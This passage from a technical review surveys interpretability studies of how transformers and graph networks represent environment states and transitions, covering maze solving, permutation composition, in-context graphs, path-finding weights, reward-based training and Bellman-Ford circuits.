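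Davis and colleagues also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The paper's abstract gives these edits a success rate of 41%, but the unedited network also scored 41% on the target board, and the edits improved on this only slightly. In another control, they added the activations from six tokens later in the same game. This reduced the probability of legal moves to 0.55 on the current board and raised it to only 0.62 on the later one, so adding activations at the wrong point can disrupt the network even when they come from a real position.

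The same work compares the activations for different move sequences that reach the same board. In every layer, these activations were more alike than those for random pairs of sequences, and the difference grew with depth. Davis and colleagues conclude that the network represents the board regardless of how the game reached it. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because sequences that reach the same board usually share many moves, while random pairs don't.

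### Editing the connections of a maze

Edits to maze-solving transformers can change the transitions themselves, whereas changing a piece or a disc alters only the represented state. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on prompts that list a maze's connections in random order, each written as two neighbouring cells followed by a semicolon. The prompt ends with a start and a target cell, and the network must write out the path between them, one cell at a time. The mazes contain no loops, so only one path is correct. The two best networks, Stan and Terry, which differ mainly in how they encode the position of each token, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

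In both networks, some first-layer heads collected information about each connection at the semicolon after it. All four of Terry's first-layer heads and three of Stan's eight attended from the semicolon mostly to the tokens one and three places back, which name the two connected cells. One of Stan's three heads attended mostly to cells that would be one colour on a chessboard, and the other two mostly to cells of the opposite colour. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so the three heads together cover both ends of every connection.

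Spies and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer, and used decision trees to find the features that signalled each connection. Terry had one feature per connection. Stan had two, one specific to the connection and one that appeared for all connections. To check that the heads produced these features, the researchers replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection. The features changed when they replaced the outputs of the heads that the attention patterns had implicated, with the same division between cells. This is a form of head ablation, but it measures the effect on an internal feature, not on the path.

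Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature to a high value at every semicolon, since no semicolon belonged to a connection missing from the prompt. They removed a connection by setting its feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the network then behaved as it should in the altered maze. Adding connections worked more reliably than removing them. They suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Alternatively, later layers may have recovered a removed connection from the prompt, which still lists both of its cells, much as Othello-GPT restored a disc.

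Adding a connection in Stan's activations worked in 35% of cases, and removing one never worked. But the removal tests started with mazes that had more connections than those in Stan's training data, and Stan could not solve these mazes even without an edit, so the failed removals are not evidence of whether it uses connections. The successful additions are more informative, because Stan sometimes handled an extra connection in its activations even though it could not handle a longer prompt.

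Sparse autoencoders thus helped with interventions on the mazes but not on chess. Davis and colleagues attribute their poor results to how the autoencoders were trained, which rewards accurate reconstruction but not separating pieces from squares. In Terry, the autoencoder happened to separate the connections cleanly. Each connection is an entry in the maze's adjacency matrix, but the network gets it from the prompt, not from its parameters.

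### Reaching the right state without single steps

An edit shows that later computation depends on a state, but not how the network computed that state. Li, Guo and Andreas studied this question with permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. The input is a sequence of permutations $a_0,a_1,\dots,a_t$, which serve as actions. The state is their combined effect, $s_t=a_0a_1\cdots a_t$, and the transition function is $s_t=s_{t-1}a_t$. They trained language models on 100-step sequences with three or five objects. The loss compared the model's output with the true state at every position, so the models had to produce states, but it did not specify how to compute them.

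A sequential algorithm would apply the transition function once per layer and need about 100 layers for 100 actions. An associative algorithm uses the fact that $(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$ equals $a_0a_1a_2a_3$. It combines neighbouring actions in the first layer, pairs of actions in the second, and so on. If $h_{t,l}$ is what position $t$ holds after layer $l$, then

$$h_{t,l}=h_{t-2^{\,l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1},$$

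which is the product of the latest $2^l$ actions, or of all actions if there are fewer. Seven layers are enough for 100 actions, because $2^7=128$. To compute $s_7$, for example, the last step combines $s_3$ with the product $a_4a_5a_6a_7$. The code for $s_7$ doesn't depend on codes for $s_4$, $s_5$ or $s_6$.

The parity-associative algorithm adds a shortcut by computing the parity of the state first, then working out the rest of the state associatively. Every permutation can be written as a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity of the state depends only on how many odd permutations the sequence contains, not on their order, so a network can compute it in a few early layers.

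These algorithms produce different results under probing and patching. In their patching experiments, Li, Guo and Andreas changed only the first action of a sequence, then restored the original activations in a single layer from the first position up to some later position. The length of the restored stretch shows how far information about the first action has spread.

| Algorithm | State probe | Parity probe | Stretch needed to restore the answer |
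|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | succeeds at about one more position per layer | improves with the state probe, or not at all | grows by about one position per layer |
| Parallel, in a fixed number of layers | succeeds everywhere after a fixed layer | also succeeds everywhere after a fixed layer | jumps to the whole sequence after a fixed layer |
| Associative | succeeds at twice as many positions per layer | in the trained models, fails until the last layer or throughout | doubles per layer |
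| Parity-associative | succeeds at twice as many positions per layer | succeeds everywhere from an early layer | doubles if the change preserves parity, otherwise soon becomes the whole sequence |

Each model showed either the associative or the parity-associative signature, and the probes and patches agreed on which. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended towards the associative algorithm, and those without pretraining towards the parity-associative one. Early attention heads that focused on odd permutations appeared only in parity-associative models. These models also continued to predict parity correctly on sequences too long for them to predict the full state, whereas associative models failed at both at the same length.

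Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the sequential algorithm. This is unsurprising for full-length sequences, since none of the models had enough layers to run it on them. They also caution that an algorithm's signatures are necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it, so the actual mechanism may be more complicated. Even so, the results are evidence that a network can reach the right state by combining transitions that each cover a block of actions, without applying the transition function one step at a time. In this sense, the associative models represent more about transitions than a table from action sequences to states would.

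*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* proposes a similar algorithm for small transformers trained on graphs. Given a list of edges, a start and a goal, the transformers had to output the next node on a path to the goal. The paper uses perturbed attention weights and patched activations to reconstruct a computation in which each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it. If node 3 is in node 1's set and node 5 is in node 3's set, a layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. Merging sets this way can double the number of steps they cover in each layer, from one to two, then four, then eight. The transformers had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help.

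This may also help explain why Othello-GPT can represent a late board with only eight layers. But permutations are an especially easy case, because two of them combine into one permutation of the same size. The combined effect of two Othello moves depends on the discs already on the board, so there may be no compact summary of many moves.

### Representing a graph from the prompt

The networks in these experiments learned one kind of task in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, asked whether a general language model can represent a new environment from its prompt. They assigned unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" to the nodes of a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B the words that a random walk visited. When the nodes formed a ring, they gave it random pairs of neighbouring words instead. The model had to continue with a word next to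 the last one on the grid or ring.

For each word, they averaged its activations over the latest 50 tokens. As the prompt grew, the averages $h_i$ arranged themselves in the shape of the graph, visible in their two main directions of variation. Park and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. A model could also find valid continuations by looking up the current word earlier in the prompt and copying a neighbour, but the accuracy of this strategy would have risen along a different curve. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the familiar weekly ring stayed in the two main directions and the new one appeared in the next two.

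Park and colleagues tested whether the model used this geometry by changing the current word's activations so that their coordinates along the two main directions matched those of another node. They then checked whether the top prediction was now a neighbour of that node.

| Edit | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| Two main directions | 61% | 57% |
| Three main directions | 77% | 68% |

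They describe the test as preliminary. The geometry clearly affects the next word, but the gain from a third direction shows that the model uses more than the two-dimensional map.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that this use is narrow. They tested four openly available models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, on lines and grids of 16 or 25 words. The models reliably produced a valid next word when the walk was the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it, but they struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards. The activations reflected the graph about equally well in both cases, so the difference was in whether the models used them.

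A second task required the models to use the map itself. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and the models had to apply it to a new word. They did poorly, reaching about 40% at best on the small grid for one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, randomly naming a neighbour seen in the walk would score about 30% on grids and 50% on lines. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the small grid, so difficulty with the rules cannot fully explain the failures. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations reflected the graph less well in the examples than in the walk.

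They call such representations largely inert, meaning that a researcher can decode them but the model doesn't use them for the task. This is compatible with the results of Park and colleagues, who tested only how their edits changed the next word of a continuing walk. The same representation can affect that word but have little effect on the model's answer to a later question about the same graph.

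Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions), which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some did much better on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually but not always mentioned a grid of the right size, even though they didn't have to place any words on it to be marked correct.

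## Transitions read directly from transformer weights

If a network has learned one fixed environment, a researcher may be able to find the environment's transitions in the network's parameters without running it on any input. This has worked most clearly in very small transformers. With one layer and one attention head, a transformer's output is roughly a sum of two terms, each from an identifiable group of parameters.

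### A graph in two matrices

Wang, Shen and colleagues (*ALPINE*, 2024) trained transformers to find paths in a fixed directed graph. Each training sequence lists the source, the target, and then every node on a path from one to the other, so a path from A through B to D is written "A D A B D". In testing, the network receives only "A D" and has to produce a valid path. The input never lists the graph's edges. Because the symbols are states, this is the kind of sequence prediction closest to state prediction.

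Choosing the next node requires two tables, the adjacency matrix $A(i,k)$ and the reachability matrix $R(t,k)$. The entry $R(t,k)$ is 1 if some path leads from $k$ to the target $t$, and every node counts as reaching itself. A correct algorithm moves from the current node $i$ to any $k$ for which both entries are 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can run this algorithm with an arbitrarily small error rate, provided its embedding size grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The head attends only to the target, its value matrix contains $R$, and the feedforward layer contains $A$.

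To find out whether training arrives at this solution, they analysed a simplified network with attention fixed on the target and a single matrix $W^M$ as its feedforward layer. With $W^V$ as the value matrix, the score for moving to $k$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(k\mid i,t)=W^M(i,k)+W^V(t,k),$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p(k\mid i,t)$. Let $N_{itk}$ be the number of times that training paths with target $t$ step from $i$ to $k$, and $N_{it}$ the number of times they step from $i$ to anything. The gradient of the loss is then

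$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^M(i,k)}=\sum_t N_{it}\,p(k\mid i,t)-\sum_t N_{itk},$$

which is the predicted number of steps from $i$ to $k$ minus the actual number. If paths leave $i$ but never go to $k$, the gradient is always positive, and training keeps lowering $W^M(i,k)$. If some paths do take that step, the gradient turns negative once the parameter is low enough, which stops the fall. If no path leaves $i$, that row of the matrix never changes.

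By the same argument, $W^V(t,k)$ ends up high when $k$ appeared after the source on a training path to $t$, a relation Wang and colleagues call observed reachability. The source is excluded because the network never has to predict it as a next step. A training path from B to D therefore does not raise $W^V(D,B)$, the entry for whether B can reach D.

Suppose the training sequences for the four-state environment are "A B A B", "B D B D" and "C D C D". The edge from A to C is missing, and the network can infer that A reaches D only by chaining the first two sequences. The table shows the scores at A when the target is D, with 1 for a high parameter and 0 for a low one.

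| Next node | $W^M(A,k)$ | $W^V(D,k)$ | Learned score | Score from the true matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the true matrices, B and C score highest. With the learned ones, B ties with D, so the network may jump straight from A to D, although that edge doesn't exist. $W^M$ contains both edges of the correct path, but the score at A uses only A's row, so the edge from B to D doesn't affect it. The missing edge from A to C causes a second error. Because training paths leave A by other edges, training lowers the entry for A to C just as it lowers the entry for A to D, and the network cannot distinguish an edge absent from the training paths from one that doesn't exist.

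Adding a training path from a fifth state that passes through B on its way to D would break the tie, because it would raise $W^V(D,B)$ and bring B's score at A to 2. The network can therefore combine an edge from one path with reachability observed in another, which is more than memorising whole paths.

Wang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers with an embedding size of 120 on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. In one-layer, one-head networks on the smaller graphs, nearly all the attention went to the target, as the analysis assumes. To extract the adjacency matrix, they passed each node's embedding through the feedforward layer and the output matrix, leaving out attention. For 100 nodes, the large values among the entries they displayed matched the true edges exactly. The match was looser on larger graphs, because 120 dimensions cannot represent an arbitrary matrix with more than 120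 rows.

As predicted, pairs that were reachable but unobserved had almost the same average weight in the extracted reachability matrix as unreachable pairs. Accuracy also fell on test pairs that required chaining, even in networks with six layers and six heads. Wang and colleagues found consistent results in Blocksworld, a planning benchmark in which each node is an arrangement of blocks and each edge is a legal move.

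They attribute the gap to the training objective, because the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and inferring unobserved relations would raise the loss. But this explanation only applies to combinations of current node and target that occur in training. The network's predictions for other combinations do not affect the loss, so the failure must also depend on how the architecture and gradient descent determine those predictions.

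### Predicting two steps ahead

Training a network to predict several future tokens at once changes what it stores. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, added a transfer layer to the same kind of path-finding network. The layer is a matrix $W^T$ that converts the scores for the next node into scores for the node after it:

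$$\mathrm{score}_2(k'\mid i,t)=\sum_k\bigl[W^M(i,k)+W^V(t,k)\bigr]\,W^T(k,k').$$

If the network expects B next and the path then continues to D, the loss raises $W^T(B,D)$. The transfer matrix therefore comes to resemble the adjacency matrix. Zhong and colleagues compared its average entries for true and false edges in a 100-node graph:

| Training | True edges | False edges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
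| Two-token prediction | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| Two-token prediction with next-token injection | 4.01 | −0.05 | 4.06 |

Next-token injection adds the embedding of the true next node to the transfer layer's input. The layer then receives a state and learns to predict its successor, which makes it close to an explicit transition model. The larger gap is therefore less surprising than the smaller one. Both gaps are differences between averages, so they don't show how many individual edges would be misclassified if someone read them from the matrix.

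The network does not use the transfer layer when it generates a path, so the layer affects path-finding only by changing how $W^M$ and $W^V$ are trained. Suppose $W^T$ already contains the true edges, and the network trains on the path from A through B to D. If it underestimates the probability of D as the second step, the loss raises $W^V(D,k)$ for every $k$ with an edge to D. That includes C, although C has never appeared after the source on a path to D, so the network learns an unobserved reachability relation. The same update also raises $W^M(A,C)$. A to C is a real edge in this environment, but the update would have been the same if it were not.

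When Zhong and colleagues measured both effects in a simplified network, with the transfer matrix fixed to the true adjacency matrix, the benefit was much larger than the noise. In $W^V$, the average weight was 0.63 for observed reachability and 0.34 for the unobserved relations that the network could learn from the second step. In $W^M$, the average was 1.90 for true edges and 0.16 for the extra edges that the second step could introduce.

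Accuracy improved less than one might expect from these weights. The table gives the percentage of valid paths on random 100-node graphs without cycles, with a column for each number of steps from the source to the nearest node that training paths showed leading to the target. In the earlier example, this number is two for the pair A and D because the nearest such node is D itself.

| Training objective | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 or more |
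|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next node only | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two nodes, separate output heads | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Two nodes, injection, linear transfer layer | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 |
| Two nodes, injection, six-layer transfer | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |

Even the best of these networks failed on more than half of the hardest pairs. On 300-node graphs with an embedding size of 120, two-token prediction did worse than ordinary training on the two-step pairs (50% against 56%). It was slightly ahead again when Zhong and colleagues increased the embedding size to 320.

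### Learning the same graph from rewards

ALPINE's training data consist of valid paths, so the prediction target is always the correct next state. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the task and the one-layer architecture but replaces this target with rewards for paths that the network generates itself. This comparison is the closest to a like-for-like test of whether a network learns a graph without sequence prediction.

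They first analyse supervised fine-tuning, their name for ordinary training on given paths. They assume that the output depends only on the current node and the target. The best solution then reproduces how often each next node followed that pair in the training data, and any output is equally good for pairs that never occurred. In Blocksworld, every edge occurred at least once in training, but the fine-tuned network still gave low weights to some rare edges.

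Policy gradient is a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of rewarded behaviour. Wang and colleagues analyse it with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. With this reward, its loss is identical to the loss for fine-tuning on the valid paths the network has just generated. The network stores the same kind of information as it does under fine-tuning, but from a set of paths that can grow as it explores. In the experiments, test accuracy rose under policy gradient and fell when fine-tuning continued on the original paths.

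The network's answers also became less varied. Even after it solved every training pair, further updates tended to concentrate the probability on fewer valid steps, until it produced only one path per pair. In the four-state environment, for example, it would end up always going through B and give the legal step to C as little probability as an illegal one. Its output would then show only one of A's two edges. A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned network preserves more variety but lowers training accuracy somewhat.

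In Q-learning, the scores are estimates of Q-values, here without a discount. The update moves the score of each step towards the immediate reward plus the best score at the next node. With an outcome reward, this removes information about the graph from the scores. For a given target, let $b(k)$ be the best score at node $k$. A step from $j$ to any $k$ other than the target earns no immediate reward, so its score settles at $b(k)$ whatever $j$ is. Since $b(j)$ is the best score at $j$, it must be at least as large as every such $b(k)$. This holds for every node $j$, so the best scores must all be equal. Accuracy in the experiments fell to nearly zero, even though the network had started from a fine-tuned model that could find paths.

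A process reward gives feedback on every step. Wang and colleagues used $+1$ for reaching the target and $-1$ for any step that is not an edge. In the four-state environment with target D, the legal step from B to D scores 1. The step from A to B then also scores 1, because it costs nothing and leads to a node whose best score is 1. The same is true of the step from A to C. Jumping from A to D earns 1 and loses 1, for a total of 0. Values thus pass backwards along the edges, one step at a time, which is the chaining that supervised fine-tuning lacks. In the simplified network, the parameters settle at

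$$W^M(j,k)=A(j,k)-1+c_k,\qquad W^V(t,k)=R(t,k)-c_k,$$

where $c_k$ can be any number and cancels in the sum. $A$ and $R$ are the true matrices, not just the observed parts of them. Because $c_k$ can differ between columns, entries of $W^M$ are only comparable within a column, where true edges are higher than false ones by exactly 1.

| Training | What the network stores | Scores or probabilities at A with target D |
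|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | frequencies of next nodes in the given paths | B and C in proportion to the data |
| Policy gradient, outcome reward | valid steps that it has found for the training pairs | B or C, eventually only one of them |
| Q-learning, outcome reward | one constant per target | the same score for A, B and C |
| Q-learning, process reward | all edges and all reachability | 1 for B and C, 0 for A and D |

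The policy gradient theorems cover only outcome rewards, so the last row of the comparison has no policy gradient counterpart. In the experiments, Q-learning with process rewards matched policy gradient on training pairs and did significantly better on test pairs.

These results are weaker evidence for learning a graph from rewards than they first appear. All the reinforcement learning runs began with a fine-tuned network, which had already learned many edges by predicting sequences. The theorem for process rewards avoids this problem because its scores start at zero, but it assumes that the network keeps trying every possible step, including illegal ones. Since the process reward shows whether each step is an edge, the network learns adjacency from direct feedback and has to infer only reachability. With outcome rewards alone, Q-learning stored no graph, and policy gradient would get no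 signal until an untrained network happened to produce a valid path.

### Distances between embeddings

A network can also store a graph in the positions of its node embeddings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory and contrast it with storage in the lookup matrix $W$ described earlier, in which the embeddings carry no information about the graph. The simplest geometric version has no such matrix, and the score for two nodes is $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$. These vectors come from the main eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, and nodes a few steps apart get similar vectors even if they never occurred together in training.

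If one ignores the direction of the edges, the four-state environment is a square with A opposite D and B opposite C. Two of these eigenvectors give the embeddings

$$\Phi(A)=(1,0),\quad \Phi(B)=(0,1),\quad \Phi(C)=(0,-1),\quad \Phi(D)=(-1,0).$$

The dot product is 1 for a node with itself, 0 for neighbours and −1 for nodes two steps apart. An adjacency matrix would have a 0 for any two nodes that aren't neighbours, such as A and D, so it could not distinguish nodes two steps apart from nodes twenty steps apart or not connected.

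However, single steps become less precise. Each node scores highest with itself, so the network needs some other mechanism to suppress that score. The dot product is also symmetric, so on its own it cannot record that A leads to B but B does not lead to A. This simple kind of geometric memory therefore represents distances better than it represents a transition function.

The evidence comes from path-star graphs, whose separate paths all start at one root. The first node after the root is the hardest token to predict from the end of a path. With a lookup matrix, the network would have to trace the path back one edge at a time, for up to ten edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on all the individual edges and, for 75% of the paths, on predicting only this first node. On the remaining paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy reached 100% in some settings. This was possible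 because the first and last nodes of a path had more similar embeddings than nodes from different paths, so a network could pick the root's neighbour most similar to the given end point.

This structure formed even in networks trained only on single edges, which could then learn the first-node task and solve unseen paths. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that the network could not arrange them, it failed at the task, which supports the claim that the network depends on the geometry.

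It is less clear why the geometry forms, since a lookup matrix would fit the edges equally well. On very small graphs, a lookup matrix formed within about two steps of gradient descent, while the geometry took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found that the geometry formed without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorisation. They trace the geometry to gradient descent's tendency to favour a graph's main eigenvectors. They studied this tendency in a simpler two-layer model, but leave the explanation for transformers open.

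These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion in *ALPINE* that current transformers cannot learn reachability by chaining. One likely reason for the difference is that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on every edge in both directions, which they found important on large graphs, while *ALPINE*'s training paths only run forwards. The tasks and networks also differ, so the limitation may come from *ALPINE*'s training setup rather than from transformers in general.

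### A transition matrix in an attention pattern

So far, the states have been visible in the sequence. When they are hidden, a network can still represent the belief-state geometry found by probes, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* traces how one attention layer begins to build it. The experiments use Mess3, the process with three hidden states. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. Its transition matrix $T$ has the eigenvalues 1 and $\zeta=1-3x$, the second of them twice. If $p$ is a belief about the state at some moment and $\pi$ is the uniform distribution, the belief $n$ steps later, with no further observations, satisfies

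$$p\,T^{n}-\pi=\zeta^{n}(p-\pi).$$

Old evidence thus loses a fixed share of its influence at every step. For $x=0.15$, $\zeta$ is 0.55, so a symbol's effect on the belief shrinks to 55%, then 30%, then 17%.

From this, the paper derives that a single attention head should learn to weight a symbol $n$ places back in proportion to $\zeta^n$, whatever the symbol is. The value vector for each symbol should point in the direction in which that symbol shifts the belief. Trained networks matched both predictions closely. Attention weights usually vary with the input, but here they hardly do, so they reflect something fixed in the parameters. Within the Mess3 family, the decay rate is enough to calculate $x$ and with it the whole matrix $T$.

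Values of $x$ above one third are a stricter test. They make $\zeta$ negative, so the influence of past symbols should alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, and networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. The network with two heads learned the expected solution, in which the heads have opposite value vectors and together produce the alternation.

Probing left open whether the network updates each belief from the previous one. This result shows that the attention layer instead adds separate corrections for all past symbols. Their sum only approximates the correct belief, and the feedforward layer then brings it close to the correct one. The network's parameters therefore reflect $T$, although the network never applies $T$ one step at a time. So far the evidence is limited to small networks and this one family of processes, and the fit is best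 when each symbol is a moderately reliable sign of the hidden state.

### Parameters that contain a procedure

An adjacency matrix in a transformer's parameters can describe which positions in a sequence depend on which earlier ones, rather than the environment's states. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences that each had a new, randomly drawn transition matrix, so memorising any one matrix would not help with the next sequence. The dependencies between positions stayed the same across sequences.

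In an ordinary random walk, each position depends on the one before it. The network can then estimate the current transition matrix by counting:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s)=\frac{\text{number of times } s' \text{ followed } s}{\text{number of times anything followed } s}.$$

Suppose walks in the four-state environment restart at A, and the input is "A B D A C D A". B and C have each followed A once, so each gets a probability of one half. The first attention layer copies the previous symbol into each position. The second finds the positions whose previous symbol matches the current symbol and averages the symbols at those positions. This mechanism is called an induction head.

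Nichani and colleagues found an adjacency matrix in the first layer's parameters. Its rows and columns are positions in the sequence, so it records, for example, that position 5 depends on position 4, but not whether one state leads to another. They prove that gradient descent finds this matrix in a simplified network when each position depends on at most one other, because the gradient is largest for the pairs of positions that share the most information.

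Networks can also learn a procedure of this kind through multi-token prediction. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), each prompt lists the edges of a new graph, in which two paths leave the start node and one leads to the target. With five nodes per path, networks trained to predict only the next token chose correctly half the time, no better than guessing. Networks trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

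Huang and colleagues analysed a two-layer network on paths of three nodes. Each edge appears in the prompt as two consecutive tokens, and the prompt ends with the target followed by the start node. In the first layer, each token learns to attend to the one before it, so the start node attends to the target, and the second node of each edge attends to the first. The second layer finds the target in the list of edges, where the first layer has already copied in the node that leads to it, which is the correct next step. Both layers can do this with matrices that don't encode any particular edge.

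Next-token training fails to find this solution because the second layer initially averages over all positions. The first layer's gradient then shifts attention away from the previous position and towards positions where the answer might be. The additional prediction, two tokens ahead, is read directly from the first layer. Its answer is the target, which is always one position back, so the first layer gets a clear signal before the second has learned anything. Huang and colleagues observed similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on larger graphs of the same kind. If the graph changes, these networks need only a new prompt, whereas a network that stores its edges in $W^M$ has to be retrained.

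## Graph networks: whether messages and attention match the true interactions

A transformer can store an environment's adjacency matrix in its parameters because each state has its own token and embedding. Most message-passing networks instead receive the edges with each input and apply the same two functions, $\psi$ and $\phi$, at every node of every graph. Unless the input labels nodes individually, their parameters can encode a general rule for how a node combines its neighbours' values, but not which state leads to which in a particular graph.

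Such a rule can be a transition function if the state is the list of node values and the graph stays fixed. Shortest-path algorithms are a good test case because researchers know the correct rule exactly and can compare it with the network's learned parameters.

### The Bellman-Ford step

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. The source starts at 0. All other nodes start at $\beta$, a number larger than the sum of all edge lengths, which stands for infinity. If $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$, each step computes

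$$d_v^{(k)}=\min_{u\in\mathcal{N}_v\cup\{v\}}\bigl(d_u^{(k-1)}+w_{uv}\bigr),$$

where $w_{vv}=0$, so a node can keep the distance it already has. After $k$ steps, $d_v^{(k)}$ is the length of the shortest route to $v$ with at most $k$ edges.

Take the four-state environment as an undirected graph with source A, and let the edge lengths be 1 for A–B, 4 for A–C, 5 for B–D and 1 for C–D. With $\beta=100$, the distances are:

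| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In the second step, D compares $1+5=6$ through B, $4+1=5$ through C, and its current distance of 100, and takes the smallest, 5. Planners built on graph networks, such as XLVIN, use a similar update for values instead of distances.

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with the same structure. In each layer, one learned function takes each neighbour's vector and edge length, the network takes the minimum of the results, and a second learned function updates the node. The minimum is built into the architecture, so training mainly has to find how to add edge lengths to distances. If the simplest version, which has one layer and five parameters, gives nearly correct outputs on eight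 graphs of one or two edges, it is guaranteed to compute a nearly correct step on any graph.

A larger network can fit a few small graphs in many ways, so the main theorem adds a penalty for every nonzero parameter. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1M\sum_{v}\bigl|\,d_v^{(K)}-\hat d_v\,\bigr|+\eta\,\lVert\theta\rVert_0 .$$

Here $\hat d_v$ is the network's output, $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training graphs, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero parameters. The theorem requires the training set to include a particular collection of small graphs, most of them single paths with $K+1$ edges. The network needs $L\ge K$ layers, whose learned functions have $m$ layers each. The penalty $\eta$ must be smaller than $1/\bigl(2M(mL+mK+K)\bigr)$, and the loss must be within $\varepsilon$ of its global minimum, where $0<\varepsilon<\eta$. Every output is then between $1-M\varepsilon$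 and $1+M\varepsilon$ times the correct $K$-step distance, for graphs of any size whose edge lengths are nonnegative and add up to less than $\beta$.

The proof counts nonzero parameters. A network can carry out $K$ steps exactly with $mL+mK+K$ of them, and no network can fit the chosen graphs well with fewer. One more than this would raise the loss by $\eta$, which is more than the permitted $\varepsilon$, so the network must use the minimum number. With so few parameters, its computation reduces to $K$ updates of a single number per node.

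This guarantee covers networks that reach a low enough loss, but it doesn't show that training gets them there. Gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of nonzero parameters, so in the experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values. They trained two-layer networks on two steps of the algorithm and tested them on other graphs with up to 200 nodes. The relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. On sparse random graphs of 1,000 nodes, the errors were 0.0035 and 0.0183, respectively. When they ran each network three times in a row to take six steps, the error with the penalty stayed low, at 0.0041, while the error without it rose to 0.0951.

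The sparse network's parameters also pass the consistency check for transitions, in which updating the code for one state must give the code for the next. The first layer multiplies distances and edge lengths by some positive number $a$, so each node holds $a$ times its one-step distance. The second layer multiplies this by $1/a$ before adding the next edge length. The training targets were always two steps ahead, so the network had to learn the single step without being trained on it directly, although having one layer per step made this much easier.

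### Recovering the circuit

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, repeated this training and searched the network for its circuit, a small set of connections between neurons that is enough to reproduce its output. Removing each of the network's 18,240 connections in turn would take one run per connection, so they estimated the effects instead. They ran the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy, in which all edge lengths were zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes were swapped. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are neuron $i$'s activations in the two runs, the connection from $i$ to $j$ gets the score

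$$(z_i'-z_i)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\psi_j},$$

where $\psi_j$ now stands for neuron $j$ and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Because every node of the graph passes through the same neurons, they averaged the scores over nodes as well as graphs.

The resulting circuit had 10 connections, the minimum from the theorem for two steps, two layers and two-layer functions ($4+4+2$). On its own, it had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the network's error exceeded 21,000. Training from four other random starting points gave circuits that worked the same way with different neurons. Picking the largest parameters also found the 10 connections, so in this case the sparsity penalty had already isolated the circuit.

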